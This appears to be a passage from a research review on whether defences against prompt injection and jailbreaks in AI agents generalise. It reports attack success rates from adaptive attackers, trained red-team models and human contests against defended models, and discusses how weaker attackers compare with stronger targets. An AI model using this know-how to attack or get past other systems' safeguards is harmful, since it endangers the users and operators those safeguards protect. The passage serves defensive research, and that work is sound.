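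Three of the defences worked by training a model on examples of attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image networks, where training on a fixed set of altered images also failed against new attacks. Training gave image networks meaningful protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the network during training.

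These results show that a determined attacker could still find a failure in most scenarios, but not how many failures the repairs had removed. Suppose the bank's assistant fails on 1,000 wordings of a forbidden request, and a repair fixes 990 of them. An attacker who keeps trying will still eventually succeed, but someone who picks one of the 1,000 wordings at random will now succeed only 1% of the time. PubDef, the image defence, similarly resisted most attacks built on public models but none that followed its own gradient.

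In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a repair that seems to have made a model more vulnerable to a different family of attacks. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on fixed attacks plus new ones from an automated attacker. The new attacks clustered around two templates. Afterwards, one family of attacks that the model had not seen in training succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

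Damianakis and Psounis cite this rise as evidence that narrow training data leave a model exposed. But the same training lowered the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, and that of an adaptive search from 57.5% to 40.0%. The repair therefore generalised on average, although unevenly. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed from 61.9% to 49.5%.

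A change of setting can also undo a repair. Damianakis and Psounis report an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. After Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted.

### Repairs that reached further

He, Wang and colleagues got much better results when they also trained the model to check whether each action followed from the user's request. The average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell to 4.2%, and the adaptive search's fell to 27.5%. The model also completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, up from 49.5% without the check. A repair can therefore generalise to more attacks if the model learns what the failures have in common.

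ReTA, the finished defence from He, Wang and colleagues, adds more varied attacks and further training. It kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on two models. The test was small, with about 40 scenarios per model, although the researchers chose scenarios in which the models were vulnerable.

It is less clear how much the variety of the attacks contributed. He, Wang and colleagues compared an automated attacker that earned a reward for new strategies with one that did not. They trained new defenders on each attacker's output in five successive phases and tested them on an unseen family of attacks. The success rate of the unseen attacks fell from 50% to 20% with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. These trends suggest that variety helps, but the two runs started 30 percentage points apart and finished only five apart.

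*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for the value of variety. It reports that most jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills, and that a small dictionary of these skills can account for unseen attacks. Models trained on varied combinations of the skills also resisted unseen jailbreaks well. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the study found that robustness to unseen attacks improved as the training data covered more skills, even when the amount of data stayed the same.

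OpenAI tested generalisation on a much larger scale with GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded some datasets, and all tasks in which an agent writes software, from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the contest.

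These results show that training on weaker attacks can protect a model against stronger attacks and in new kinds of task. However, GPT-Red supplied both the training data and many of the test attacks. The human attacks were fixed texts from 2025, so the attackers could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. The comparison between models also does not isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because OpenAI had used GPT-Red's predecessors in training since GPT-5.2 and each new model differed from the last in other ways.

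Tests of Claude Haiku 5.5 with an outside attacker provide some evidence on whether repairs generalise. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in four of 97 scenarios, and AutoPI's full run, with hundreds more attempts per scenario, succeeded in only six. If the model had learned to resist only a few kinds of attack, AutoPI's 132 sub-techniques would probably have found more gaps. But Anthropic may have trained the model on many of the same kinds of attack, in which case the result is weaker evidence of generalisation.

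Some repairs restrict what an agent can do, so they don't depend on examples of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis took one successful attack from each scenario that AutoPI had broken on Qwen3.6-35B and replayed it against three such defences. In the 351 scenarios that all three supported, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks worked again. The attacks were not adapted to the defences, and adapted ones may succeed more often. The defences also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

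### Can a weaker attacker test a stronger model?

A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attacker is weak. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers were language models that imitated human jailbreakers. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues used these results to draw a curve that predicts the success rate against a given target from the capability gap between attacker and target.

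If the bank keeps the same automated red team while its assistant becomes more capable, the curve predicts that the red team will succeed less often even if nobody repairs anything. A clean result would then be weaker evidence of safety.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that specialised training can make up for part of the gap. Climbing the Hill describes an attacker with only 4 billion parameters, trained against increasingly robust targets. It broke 84.1% of the AgentDojo scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. But against Haiku 5.5 it broke five of 97 scenarios, one more than the standard attack. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and in a test of ten data-theft tasks it kept making progress on the harder ones after ordinary GPT-5.5 had stalled.

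Weaker attackers may also have narrower coverage. He, Mitra and colleagues ran ASPIRE with several attacking models against Gemini 3.7 Flash. On one benchmark, the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 26.5% of tests, compared with 52.4% when Gemini 3.7 Flash attacked a copy of itself. The lighter model did better on another benchmark (42.3% against 37.8%), but its successes were concentrated in fewer kinds of harm. On a scale where 1 means an even spread over all kinds, it scored 0.59 and the stronger model scored 0.90.

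People can find failures that automated attackers miss. On a selection of the defences and scenarios that Nasr and colleagues studied, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a contest collectively succeeded every time. This compares many people with one program. GPT-Red later outperformed human red teamers, but on a different set of scenarios, and it could refine each attack against the target before submitting it.

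It is still unclear why attackers break so few scenarios on Haiku 5.5. AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B to write its attacks, and a stronger model might have found more that worked. Damianakis and Psounis did not vary the attacking model.

### Few broad regions or many small ones?

The evidence so far fits neither a picture in which a model's failures form a few broad regions nor one in which they form many small, unrelated regions particularly well. Examples from each region might be enough to repair most failures if the regions were few and broad, but if they were many, small and unrelated, each repair would stop only a few attacks and new searches would keep finding others.

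Jailbreaks reuse skills, and training that relied heavily on two templates improved Qwen3-4B on average. Both findings suggest that many failures are related. But the same training made one unseen family of attacks more successful, and adaptive attackers still found failures in most of the repaired systems that Nasr and colleagues tested. The shape of adversarial regions may also differ between models, since GPT-Red's attacks on one opponent did not always work on another.

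The concentration of successes on a few techniques is weak evidence about the shape of adversarial regions. One technique appeared in nearly all of Climbing the Hill's successes, but 33 others also worked on the same model. The attacker's reward could produce this concentration even if the regions were all the same size.

Counts of techniques don't settle the question either. A technique is a category that people use to describe attacks, and the model may respond differently to attacks in the same category. Thirty-four techniques could all exploit one weakness, as many different prompts do in the toy assistant that counts "pleases". There could also be thousands of wordings within a single technique that each need a separate repair.

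Researchers could investigate the shape by training copies of a model, each on attacks from a single technique. A new adaptive attacker would then test each copy with fresh wordings of that technique and with every other technique. If the attacker's success rate fell across most techniques, the failures would probably come from a few shared weaknesses. If it fell only for wordings close to the training examples, there would probably be many small regions. AutoPI's successful attacks would be suitable training data because they are already labelled by technique, but Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a model on them.
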